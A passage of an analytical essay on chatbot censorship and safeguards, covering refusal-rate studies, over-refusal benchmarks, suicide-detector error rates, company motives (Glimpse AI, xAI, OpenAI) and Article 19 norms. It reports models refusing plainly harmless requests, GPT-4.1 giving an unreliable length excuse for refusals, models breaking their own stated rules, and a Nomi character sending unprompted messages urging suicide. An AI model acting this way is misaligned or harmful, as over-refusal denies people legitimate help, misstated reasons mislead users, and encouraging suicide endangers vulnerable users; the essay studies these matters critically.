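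The low averages suggest that most discussion of social issues gets through. But the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals was the length of the text, so not all of its 3.9% refusal rate should be counted as lost political speech. That reason was unreliable, since GPT-4.1 gave it when refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs but repeated a longer article in more than 380 other cases.

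The changes over time are more troubling than the averages. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change of policy. Texas legislators were debating a bill against abortion medication at the time, but nobody has shown a connection. Two weeks earlier, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image had risen from 20% to 60%.

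These percentages rest on very few pages. GPT-5's rise to 20% came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused the abortion history page every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers, so that refusal is unlikely to be due to chance.

Asking a chatbot to repeat a whole article word for word is also odd. GPT-5 often offered a summary when it refused, so a user who wanted the information could still get much of it. However, the study's totals exclude replies that changed or omitted text without telling the user. A user may object to those more than to an open refusal, because she cannot tell that anything is missing.

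### Whether safer models must refuse more harmless requests

Over-refusal is a model's rejection of a lawful and harmless request. Developers who resist safeguards often treat over-refusal as an unavoidable result of preventing harm, and some measurements support them. *SSP-Bench*, a set of tests published in September 2026, found a strong correlation (0.836 out of a possible 1) between how well models resisted harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones close to a sensitive subject. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. On average, models refused 13.3% of harmless questions about sensitive history and politics, but 3.3% of those that touched on illegal activities.

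Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached a different result with 21 open-weight models, most of them older and smaller. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content in reply to toxic ones, and found almost no relationship between the two. Four of the models show why:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
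|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a developer can keep the rate of harm low without refusing a large share of harmless requests. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Al Hasan and Biswas also gave a model credit when it answered a toxic prompt harmlessly instead of refusing it. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. The correlation in *SSP-Bench* probably reflects how developers tend to build models today, with Qwen-2.5-7B as an exception.

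Many of the mistaken refusals were absurd. Llama-3-8B declined to help someone set up a debate website focused on free speech. It also refused to respond to a person who had written that they were proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory. Neither refusal made anyone safer. The model apparently reacted to the subject and ignored what the person had said about it.

Safeguards can also heavily burden one group even when the average refusal rate is low. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials with harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused less than 1% of all prompts in the standard version of the test, including the riskier ones. The harmless set contained only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But a biologist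 whose requests resemble those prompts would find Opus 4.7 nearly useless for that work, even if it rarely refuses other users.

These tests all use plainly harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) examined a harder kind, in which the user wants help breaking a rule that does not deserve obedience. One of its 1,290 invented cases concerns a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Models from seven families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, refused 75.4% of such requests. In most replies, the model engaged with the reason the rule was indefensible, but it often still declined to help.

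Some of those requests involve breaking a law, so not every refusal is over-refusal as defined here, and a developer may reasonably hesitate to let a model decide which laws are unjust. But a tenant trying to get around a landlord's unfair rule is different from someone evading the police, and a model that refuses both denies the tenant help for no good reason.

### What to do when a detector flags a user

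Safeguards against suicide often depend on a detector, a program that looks for signs of danger in what people write. How much harm it prevents and how much speech it blocks depend partly on its accuracy, but more on what the company does with the people it flags. The example below uses OpenAI's estimate of the share of users at risk and invented error rates for the detector.

Imagine a chatbot with 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. The detector catches 90% of them, which is 1,350 people, and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Altogether it flags 11,335 people, and only 1,350 of them, or 12%, are at risk. In general, the share of flagged people who are really at risk is

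(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all users at risk, s is the share of those the detector catches, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. When p is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates, even if f is small too. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

If the company ends every flagged conversation, it cuts off 9,985 people who were in no danger, or about seven for each person at risk. Many of them will be grieving, writing fiction or worrying about a friend, since a detector is most likely to misclassify those conversations. It is also unclear whether the other 1,350 benefit. Someone who has just admitted to wanting to die loses the conversation at that moment and may not try talking to anyone else. To justify this policy, the company would have to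 believe that ending the conversation helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it hurts a person who is not.

Wrong flags add up over time. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its mistakes fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 41% of safe users at least once in a year. In reality, it would repeatedly flag the same people, such as a bereavement counsellor, and wrongly flag nearly everyone else less often than if its mistakes were random.

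If the company instead leaves the conversation open and adds a crisis message, the same 9,985 people see a phone number they do not need. Some will find it irritating or faintly insulting, but they can still ask their question and get an answer. For the 1,350, the message may do nothing or it might prompt a call, and it takes nothing away from them. The 12% figure is therefore a strong objection to the hard stop but a very weak one to the message.

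The choice of response also affects how sensitive the detector should be. A developer can usually catch more people at risk by accepting more false alarms, or reduce the false alarms by missing more people. With the same million users, two other invented settings would give these results:

| Detector setting | At risk and flagged | At risk and missed | Wrongly flagged | Flagged users who are at risk |
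|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | about 1,000 | 51% |

A company that only shows a message could reasonably choose the second setting, which misses just 15 people at risk, because showing a phone number to 50,000 others does so little damage. A company that ends conversations would need something like the third setting, which misses 450, to keep the interruptions tolerable. In this example, the milder measure reaches more of the people who need help.

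## Telling principle from cost avoidance

A crisis message would have burdened hardly any Nomi users, so it was natural to suspect that Glimpse AI had a commercial reason for treating it as censorship. Other developers in these disputes face the same suspicion. Their statements can't settle it, because a company that sincerely opposes restrictions would say much the same thing as one protecting its revenue.

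A sincere company may still profit from its principles. Here, a company counts as sincere if it would keep its position even if the position began to lose it money. Nobody can observe that directly, but some kinds of evidence are much more informative than others.

### How far a statement should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should shift a belief. It depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false:

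odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if insincere)

Suppose that half of 200 companies are sincere, and that 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones would announce that they refuse to censor their models. Then 90 sincere companies and 80 insincere ones would make the announcement, so an observer who hears it should raise the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to only about 53%.

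Now suppose some of these companies also do something that costs them money, such as turning down a large customer who wants a model that never criticises a certain government. If 70% of the sincere companies and 20% of the insincere ones would do this, 63 sincere and 16 insincere companies remain, and the probability that one of them is sincere rises to 80%. For a company that has the same opportunity and doesn't take it, the probability falls to 30%.

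These percentages are invented, and a more suspicious observer would end up less convinced. Someone who initially thought only 20% of companies were sincere would put this company's chance of being sincere at about 50% after the same statement and the same act. Repeating the statement adds almost no evidence of sincerity, since a company that has adopted a slogan can repeat it without any further effort.

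The act is strong evidence of principle only if an insincere company would lose more than it gained by doing it. The economist Michael Spence built his 1973 theory of signalling on this idea. If turning down the customer also brought admiring headlines, perhaps 60% of insincere companies would do it, and the probability that the company was sincere would rise only to 57%.

Judge Donovan Frank reasoned similarly about xAI's delay in challenging Minnesota's nudification law. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, he wrote that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", though the appeals court later granted the injunction he had refused.

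### Five tests

Five questions about a company's conduct are more informative than its stated reason.

1. Did it publish the rule before the incident? A company that writes its rule after a complaint can shape the rule to excuse whatever happened.

2. Does it apply the rule alike to friends, critics and governments? A company that defends its own product's insults and condemns a rival's is probably defending the product.

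3. Does it bear a cost for the rule? The cost might be lost customers, a fine or exclusion from a country.

4. Did it consider milder measures? Someone whose real objection is to censorship should welcome a fix that removes no words.

5. Does it explain its exceptions? Nearly every developer blocks something. A company with a principle should be able to say why child abuse material, for example, falls outside it.

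Counting how many tests a company passes would be misleading, because a large company can pass the first and last by employing people to write policies, while a company of seven, like Glimpse AI, may fail them because nobody had the time. The cost test is the hardest to fake. The test of even application is the next hardest, because a company has to apply its principle consistently in public for years. Psychologists have studied what happens when people fail to do this.

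### Selective appeals to free speech

In *Freedom of Racist Speech* (2017), Mark White and Christian Crandall of the University of Kansas asked whether people invoke free speech as a principle or as cover for a prejudice they share. They reported eight studies with 1,624 participants recruited online.

In one study that shows the method well, 251 people were told that a phone company had fired an employee over a Facebook post. In one version he had abused Black people, and in the other he had abused the police in similar terms. Participants rated how far the firing violated his right to free speech. When the post was about Black people, participants with more anti-Black prejudice saw more of a violation. When it was about the police, prejudice made no difference. If prejudiced people simply valued free speech more, they would have seen more of a violation in both versions.

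Across seven of the studies, with 1,078 participants, the correlation between prejudice and defending racist speech as free speech was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the three control conditions, which involved the police, insulted coworkers or an article about pastry, it was 0.09. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the variation had other sources. White likewise called it "irresponsible to say that everyone who makes this 'free speech' argument is prejudiced" in a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017).

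Participants low in prejudice were selective too, endorsing free speech less when the speech was racist than when it was not. A critic of Grok who would defend an offensive novelist might ask whether she is also being selective.

White and Crandall also looked for the motive. In three experiments, they found no sign that prejudiced people were protecting their self-esteem. Two others suggested that prejudiced people felt their own freedom to speak was under threat. In one of these, people who had just written about a time when they could not voice an opinion endorsed free speech more strongly than people who had written about their daily routine. A selective appeal to free speech can therefore be sincere. An executive may feel censored when a regulator criticises his product but not when it criticises a competitor's.

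The findings transfer only loosely to companies. The participants were individuals judging a stranger's punishment, with no money at stake. A company has no single attitude for a questionnaire to measure, and lawyers or publicists may write its statements. The studies also compared hundreds of people, while only a handful of developers have made the censorship argument, too few for a meaningful correlation. The method is more useful than the numbers because an observer can apply much the same test to a company's public record. White and Crandall changed whom the speech attacked and checked whether participants still applied the principle.

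### X and government removal demands

Elon Musk's companies have left the longest record of this kind. Governments often demand that X, which now belongs to xAI, remove posts. In the first half of 2021, before Musk bought it, the platform, then called Twitter, received 43,387 legal demands and acted on 54% of them, the South China Morning Post reported. By the first half of 2024 the share had risen to 71%, according to Quartz. In the following six months, X acted on 79,438 of 97,006 requests, or 82%, according to its *Global Transparency Report H2 2024*.

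Japan sent 71% of those requests, and X's compliance rate without Japan is 78%. During 2024, X complied more often with requests from each main source, so the overall rise did not come only from a change in who sent them. Its rate went from 68% to 86% for Turkey, from 73% to 90% for South Korea, from 79% to 84% for Japan and from 80% to 90% for the EU.

These figures are weaker evidence against Musk's reputation as an opponent of censorship than they first appear. X's report does not break the requests down by subject, so a demand about a fraudulent advertisement counts the same as one about a politician. X can also withhold a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere, which is milder than deleting it. Refusing can also be expensive. Social Media Today noted that X had resisted court orders in Brazil, which suspended the platform in 2024. X lost one of its larger markets for more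 than a month and then complied. An insincere company probably would not have held out for so long, so the episode counts in Musk's favour on the test of cost.

X acted on a larger share of the EU's requests than of Turkey's, which is awkward for critics who often accuse Musk of obeying strongmen and defying European democracies.

X's conduct in India is easier to defend than the percentages alone suggest. In 2024 it withheld accounts and posts linked to farmers' protests on government orders, but said publicly that it disagreed. It also criticised an Indian government portal that sends blocking orders to platforms, calling it a form of censorship outside the law. The New Indian Express' *X will have to comply with Indian law amid Musk's push* (2026) reported Musk's announcement in August 2026 that X would show users which government had demanded a restriction and why. An Indian official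 replied that some of the orders were meant to stay confidential. A company that obeys a law it opposes and tells the public what it has removed behaves much like the developer that fixes an output while lobbying against a law.

Musk also has a principle that could explain the compliance. In April 2022, while he was buying Twitter, he wrote that by free speech he simply meant "that which matches the law". On that definition, X should obey lawful orders in Turkey and India, but also in Britain, where ministers were threatening to enforce an existing law when Musk accused them of wanting an excuse for censorship. His best reply is the argument from proportionality, which is much less sweeping than his accusation.

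The inconsistency is clearer in X's own rules. In the second half of 2024, X removed 143,813 posts and suspended 51,449 accounts for non-consensual nudity. Its policy covered explicit images "whether the content is AI-generated or organically created". DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that X's rules also prohibited sexually objectifying someone without consent, which would cover many of the bikini pictures. X had therefore been enforcing a similar rule against its users more than a year before critics wanted it to apply one to Grok.

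Musk was also harder on a competitor than on his own company. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, he called the output "insane", and Google switched off the model's image generation until it could fix the problem. DiResta and Szóka observe that those pictures were silly but nowhere near illegal. When Grok generated images undressing real women, xAI first responded by limiting the tool to paying users.

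### The five companies compared

The table applies the tests to five developers, with Mistral AI as the example of a company that releases open models. "Not examined" marks a gap in the evidence gathered for this comparison, so the company might pass or fail that test. "Unknown" and "unclear" mean that the available evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Test | Glimpse AI | xAI | OpenAI | Character.AI | Mistral AI |
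|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published the rule first | Unclear: "uncensored" was a marketing claim of uncertain date | No: X's existing rules banned many of the images | Yes: published its rule on adult autonomy two months before Adam Raine's death | Not examined | Partly: opposed censorship at launch, but disclosed the lack of moderation only after criticism |
| Applies it alike | Doubtful: shut a critic out of its Discord chat | No: condemned Gemini's output and defended Grok's | Partly: GPT-5.2 refused criticism of permissive and restrictive governments at similar rates; the rest not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
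| Bears a cost | None visible: the lack of filters attracted users | Mixed: X lost Brazil for weeks, but xAI kept selling access to Grok's image tool | Little: adult mode is still on hold | None visible: the free-speech claim was a defence against damages | Unclear: gives models away, which may also attract customers |
| Considered milder measures | No sign of it: treated a helpline message as censorship | Late: a narrower block came after 16 days | Yes: offers a crisis line and keeps talking | Yes: filters that notify the user, and age limits | Late: released a moderation tool 14 months after its first model |
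| Explains exceptions | Unknown how its later self-harm instruction fits "uncensored" | Partly: ties some limits to local law | Mostly: publishes ranked rules with sample answers | Not examined | Partly: says application makers should set limits |

Glimpse AI does worst, and engineering cost hardly explains why. A crisis message is one of the least expensive fixes, and even a company with seven employees could have added one. A likelier explanation is that the company wanted to protect the appeal of an unfiltered companion. It marketed Nomi as having "memory and a soul" and, according to The Conversation, as showing "zero judgement". A helpline number mid-conversation would remind users that the companion is a product, and might make some feel judged. This explanation is an inference from the marketing, though, and no internal document confirms it.

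Neglect would explain the reply to Al Nowatzki at least as well. The support specialist may have repeated a marketing line without anyone senior considering the request, in which case the company was neither acting on principle nor protecting its revenue. The Bayesian example omits this possibility because it assumes every company is either sincere or insincere. Neglect became less plausible after a journalist had sent detailed questions and a regulator had sent a formal notice, because by then Glimpse AI knew exactly what people were asking for.

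In the company's favour, its representative wrote to Guo about suicide, "If we had the perfect answer, we'd certainly be using it," which sounds more like uncertainty than indifference. But in the same statement, the representative welcomed "white hat reports" from people who probe a system to help make it safer. Nowatzki had sent the company such a report before he lost access to its Discord chat. A company so reluctant to restrict a chatbot's language has no obvious reason to silence a customer without telling him why.

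The evidence about xAI is mixed. Limiting image generation to paying users looked like profiting from the scandal, but DW reported that it was meant as a safety measure to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Payment details do make abusers easier to trace. Nolan reported at the time that the limit shut out the vast majority of users, so it presumably reduced activity somewhat, though it also gave people a reason to subscribe. But the limit could not protect women from abusers who were willing to pay.

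xAI later told the Minnesota court that changing Grok could cost it money and users, according to Ticong. A critic might treat this as a confession that revenue was the real concern, but a company seeking an injunction has to show that it will suffer harm. A sincere xAI would have made the same argument, so it says very little about motive. Ticong also reports that xAI disabled nudification in the state and that its moderation of image-editing prompts there rose by more than 10%. That increase could consist of abusive requests or harmless ones, and only the second would support xAI's warning about lost speech.

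Musk's changing explanations are more revealing. DiResta and Szóka report that he described calls to curtail Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech", but by 14 January he was blaming "adversarial hacking" and promising that xAI fixes such bugs immediately. Glimpse AI made the same switch when it called Raffaele Ciriello's test a jailbreak. A company may defend some outputs as expression and fix others as bugs, but it has to say which are which. If it switches from the first defence to the second under pressure without doing so, it seems to be looking for whichever excuse will work.

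OpenAI passes more of the tests than the other developers, though publishing rules is easier for a company of its size. Publishing a rule early doesn't make it a good one. The Raine family's complaint is that OpenAI loosened its rules before Adam died. OpenAI has also given up little for its principle of adult freedom, since it gave the promised adult mode lower priority than improvements that more users wanted.

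OpenAI published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, which a company concerned only with its legal exposure might have avoided. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. Lawyers for bereaved families can use such a number against the company. But OpenAI released the estimate while announcing that ChatGPT's replies had greatly improved, so the disclosure also served as publicity.

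Character.AI belongs in the table with a reservation. It raised the First Amendment in court as a defence against a wrongful-death claim, and it has since added filters and restricted minors. Almost any competent defence lawyer would have raised the same argument whatever the company's executives believed, so it is almost no evidence of what they believed. The evidence on Mistral is also incomplete. Arthur Mensch gave a coherent account of who should set a model's limits, but only after critics had published the model's answers. It is unknown whether Mistral would hold to that account if it meant losing a large contract.

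### When motive matters

Knowing a company's motive would not show whether its refusal was justified. Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that saving someone from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts out of duty or in the hope of a reward. Likewise, a company can be right to let a novelist write about suicide even if its motive is greed, and wrong to leave out a helpline number even if it is sincere. Whether Minnesota's law is too broad does not depend on whether xAI is suing only to save money.

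DiResta and Szóka's analysis of the word "censorship" supports this. They separate a factual claim that someone is suppressing speech, a legal claim that the suppression is unlawful, and a moral claim that it violates the values behind free speech. They accuse Musk of shifting between the three. Each claim is true or false regardless of who makes it, so replying "you only want the money" doesn't refute any of them.

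A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. Australia's regulator did not test Glimpse AI's hidden instruction against encouraging self-harm, so anyone who relies on the instruction depends partly on the company's reasons for adding it. If Glimpse AI acted only because a regulator was asking questions, it may drop the instruction when the regulator stops asking or when users complain that their companions have changed.

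Knowing a developer's motive also helps predict how it will handle a problem that nobody has complained about yet. A developer that limits its chatbot out of concern for users will probably look for trouble before it launches a new feature, while one that limits it to end a scandal may not act until the next one. The prediction only applies while the same people run the company. If Character.AI went bankrupt, for example, a buyer with quite different motives could acquire its chatbots.

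Finally, motive affects how much blame a company deserves and sometimes how much it must pay. If a jury in the Raine case found it reasonable for OpenAI to tell its model not to quit conversations about self-harm, it would hardly matter whether the company also hoped to keep users online longer. But OpenAI's motive could greatly affect any punitive damages if the jury found the instruction unreasonable.

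## Norms for deciding not to intervene

Outsiders can rarely establish why a company did not fix a harmful output, so a norm for these decisions has to work whether or not the company is sincere. There are four main proposals. One would let a company decide as it likes, as long as it publishes its rules. Another would require it to give reasons whenever it declines to act on a complaint. A third would set a few minimum protections and leave everything above them to the company. The last would have legislators write the safeguards.

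### Company discretion with public disclosure

Companies make different products, and a tool for horror writers should not have the same limits as a homework helper. If each company publishes its limits, users can choose between products, and no official has a say in what a model may write. Paul Röttger wanted roughly this kind of disclosure from Mistral AI when he complained that it had released an unmoderated model without saying so.

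Disclosure does little for a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads, since she never chose the product or read its rules. It is also useful only if the model follows the rules. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their rules for 45 categories of sensitive request, from hate speech to financial advice, and any exceptions they made. Mittal then gave each model 11,874 prompts in fresh conversations and compared the replies with the stated rules. A consistency score of 1 would mean that a model always behaved as it had said it would.

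| Model | Categories it claimed to refuse without exception | Consistency score | Main test prompts refused | Reworded versions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

Llama's stated rules called for absolute refusal most often, and its replies followed those rules least often. All four models refused much less often when the same request was written in slang, with misspellings or in another language. The size of these drops is uncertain because Mittal first searched the replies for 48 set phrases. The phrases the paper gives as examples are in English, so Mittal may have counted some refusals in other languages as compliance.

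The audit does not show that any company breaks its published policy. The rules came from the models themselves, and the questionnaire may have made them sound stricter than they are. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But a company required only to publish its rules could publish something just as unreliable.

Following a rule consistently has little value if the rule is bad. A company could achieve perfect consistency by announcing that its model will refuse everything, or nothing. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would refuse all religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post was harmless, so the mistake was in the rule. The most consistent model, o4-mini, refused 100% of a set of prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, according to Mittal. It also gave no clear rule for 13 of the 45 categories.

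### A duty to give reasons

Under this proposal, a company that receives a complaint about a harmful output and decides not to fix it, or to fix only part of it, would have to tell the person who complained why and publish a summary of its explanation. The explanation would cover the fix the person asked for and any milder fix the company considered.

Answering each request for a fix separately requires little effort from developers and takes nothing away from users. If Glimpse AI had answered Al Nowatzki's requests for a hard stop and a helpline number separately, it could have made a fair case against the hard stop, but it would have struggled to explain how a helpline number censors anyone. When a developer gives no explanation, outsiders would also be able to recognize neglect that they could otherwise easily mistake for a policy.

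However, a company can give excellent reasons for its decision and still leave the product unchanged. Its lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible, because a bereaved family could use a candid explanation to prove that the company knew of the danger. Legislators could keep such explanations out of court, but then families would lose some of their best evidence. The duty to give reasons therefore works best where a wrong decision does limited damage.

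### Minimum protections and legal mandates

Some outputs are so harmful that blocking them should not depend on a company's philosophy. Minimum protections might consist of bans on sexual images of children, on fake nudes of real people who have not consented, and on urging a user to kill himself. Companies and users would settle everything else, including erotica, gore and politics. A novelist would know in advance that the bans did not affect her, and a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads would have the same protection whichever tool he used.

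Some developers already work this way, as OpenAI does with its highest-ranked rules. In the OSCE's October 2025 *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, four international officials responsible for free expression called for industry standards that include "red lines" where the use of AI conflicts with human rights.

The main danger of requiring a minimum set of bans is that the set will keep growing. After each scandal somebody will propose one more ban, and each will sound reasonable on its own, until companies have little left to decide. Companies may also come to treat the minimum as their only obligation.

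A voluntary minimum standard doesn't constrain a company that ignores it. A law binds that company and its next owner, and it stops competitors from winning customers by leaving out a safeguard. The UN human rights office has recommended that states use a mix of regulation, supervision and incentives, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. But a law also gives officials a say in what a model may produce, and legislators are slow to correct bad drafting. Minnesota's nudification ban, for example, has no exception for consent. The companion-chatbot laws avoid much of this problem because they mostly require precautions.

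The most defensible arrangement is a short list of legally enforceable minimum protections, with a duty for developers to explain their decisions about everything else. International human-rights law offers a way to decide what belongs on the list.

### The Article 19 test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", in the text published by the Australian Human Rights Commission. A state may restrict this freedom only on certain conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee, in *General comment No. 34* (2011), explained what they require:

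1. Legality: the restriction must rest on a public law, precise enough for people to know what they may say. The law must not give officials unlimited discretion.

2. Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, or public health or morals. No other purpose counts.

3. Necessity: the aim must require the restriction. A ban on advertising in one language in order to protect another fails if the state could protect that language without restricting speech.

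4. Proportionality: the restriction must suit its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would achieve it, and not cost more than the interest it protects is worth.

The state must prove "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The list of aims does not include protecting people from their own choices, although suicide prevention can count as public health. It also omits avoiding harm to a company's reputation, which OpenAI has listed among its goals.

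People who apply the test to AI have often used it to criticise companies for restricting too much. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) found that chatbot companies' policies on disinformation and hate speech were not clear or specific enough. By April 2025 the group saw some models becoming more open. Its later *That Violates My Policies* (2025) examined eight AI companies and the laws of six jurisdictions.

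The test also casts doubt on the Thai laws that Gemini 3 Pro cited when it refused to write a flyer about the king. The UN Human Rights Committee considers heads of state legitimate targets of criticism and has expressed concern about laws against insulting them. A model that follows such a law applies a restriction that would probably fail the test.

The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), prepared for a meeting of its member governments, warns that badly designed filters can amount to censorship and that neglected moderation can help hate speech spread. It therefore recommends assessing a proposed safeguard's effect on expression before it is introduced.

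### Applying a test for states to companies

A company can fairly object that these conditions bind governments. It cannot pass laws, so it can never literally satisfy the condition of legality. A magazine does not have to prove necessity before it declines an article, and a developer that had to prove necessity for every restriction could hardly sell a storytelling app that avoids horror.

The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that the standards do not apply directly to private companies, but uses them because they are global and relatively robust, and because experts have already applied them to digital companies. Brown mentions a stronger reason: the largest social media platforms arguably exercise "law-like power" over what their users say. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult may have comparable power over what they can find out, but a small storytelling app does not.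 The test therefore fits ChatGPT better than it fits Nomi. For a dominant company, the legality condition can become a duty to publish clear rules, and the other conditions need little change.

Article 19 sets out when a restriction on expression is permissible but does not require a company to adopt one, so a company that does nothing cannot fail the test.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* state that a business should avoid causing or contributing to harm to people's rights, and they define its conduct to include "both actions and omissions". Leaving a known harmful output unfixed is an omission, and an output that encourages suicide threatens the user's rights to life and health. The principles create no new legal obligations, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011 as a standard for every business.

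The Principles call for due diligence, in which a company continually looks for such harms, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports the results. Due diligence also covers lost speech. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the Oversight Board warned that developers who neglect due diligence could extend illegitimate restrictions on expression around the world.

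How much a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes harm should stop, while one whose product is only linked to harm through another business should use whatever influence it has. Glimpse AI has the heavier duty because it runs Nomi itself. Mistral has only the lighter duty for Venice's uncensored version of a Mistral model, which might mean reconsidering the terms on which it releases its next model.

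Small companies have the same responsibility as large ones. A company with seven employees may use simpler procedures, but it should still respond seriously to severe harms. The United Nations measures severity by a harm's scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. If a company cannot deal with everything at once, it should start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide.

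### Distinctions a norm needs

Harmful outputs don't all deserve the same treatment. The most important difference is whether the risk falls on the user who chose it or on someone who never agreed to it. An adult's own choice can justify a frank account of a drug's effects, but not a fake nude of a colleague.

A user's age also matters, but children still have a right to information. OSCE's *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression* (2026) is about children's access to information and freedom of expression. A company can refuse sexual role-play with a 15-year-old and still answer her when she asks what to do about a suicidal friend. The Council of Europe similarly wants to protect children and other vulnerable people, including through crisis intervention, without creating censorship.

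A norm should also separate discussing an act from urging someone to do it. A chatbot can explain why people kill themselves, or play a grieving character, without pushing the user towards suicide. Instructions fall between the two, because for someone who has a plan, a neutral description of a method can be as dangerous as encouragement.

Finally, it matters whether the user asked for the output, because a company that blocks an unprompted message does not override anyone's choice. The table shows how these distinctions might work together.

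| Output | Who is mainly at risk | Did the user ask for it? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide scene for an adult's novel, with no usable method | Hardly anyone | Yes | Write it |
| Advice for a 15-year-old about a suicidal friend | The friend | Yes | Answer, and suggest an adult and a crisis line |
| A suicide method for an adult who has described a plan | The user | Yes | Withhold it and keep talking |
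| A morning message urging him to carry out the plan | The user | No | Never send it |
| A fake nude of a classmate | Someone who did not consent | Yes | Refuse |
| A flyer criticising a king | The user, in some countries | Yes | Write it, and mention the legal risk where there is one |

### Three requests about suicide

In his ticket, Nowatzki requested a hard stop and a crisis message. The messages his Nomi character sent while he was away suggest a third measure, a ban on encouraging suicide in unprompted messages. Suppose Glimpse AI had applied the Article 19 test to each.

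The hard stop has a legitimate aim, since preventing suicide is a matter of public health. But its wording is too vague, because Nowatzki wanted it to cover anything that sounded like suicide, and users could not have known which remarks would end a conversation. It more clearly fails the test of necessity, because Glimpse AI could have instructed the model to keep talking, withhold methods and never encourage suicide. Those instructions would have addressed the replies Nowatzki reported and left widows, nurses and novelists free to discuss the subject. The hard stop might also fail to serve its aim, because it would cut off people in danger along with the many people a detector flags by mistake.

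If engineers had needed two weeks to keep Nomi from recommending suicide methods, and nothing milder worked in the meantime, a temporary stop with a helpline number might have been the least intrusive way to protect users. That justification would have ended as soon as the repair was ready.

The crisis message hardly raises an Article 19 question. It blocks nothing, so a company that adds it voluntarily has no restriction to justify, and a company that refuses to add it cannot justify that by citing its users' freedom of expression. A government that requires the message makes the company display something it did not choose, but the law can state the duty exactly, its aim is public health, and it is hard to think of a milder measure.

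There is little evidence of how many lives such messages save, so the company should track how many people use the number and change the message if few do. A bereaved user who sees the message twenty times also has a fair complaint, and a button to dismiss the message would largely resolve it.

A ban on unprompted encouragement removes words, so it needs a justification, and it has a good one. The company can state precisely that the app must not start a conversation by urging a user to harm himself. The aim is again public health. The morning message endorsed a plan that Nowatzki had described, so the connection between the words and the threat is very direct. Nothing milder would be enough, because a helpline number beneath such a message does not undo it.

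The ban would barely restrict users. Nowatzki had switched on the feature that let his character write to him, so Glimpse AI could argue that he wanted to be surprised, but the ban would still allow every other kind of surprise. It would not violate the model's rights either, since the OSCE declaration affirms that AI cannot claim human rights. The ban is permissible, and under the Guiding Principles the company ought to adopt it because its own service sends the message.

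Encouragement that a user asks for is harder to judge. Nowatzki asked for it at the end of his first test, but a playwright may also want a character who urges another character to die. A rule about requested encouragement therefore has to depend on whether the words seem aimed at the real user. A model will sometimes misjudge this. It should lean towards caution when the user has mentioned a plan, because a playwright who is wrongly refused can explain the scene and try again.

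### Procedure

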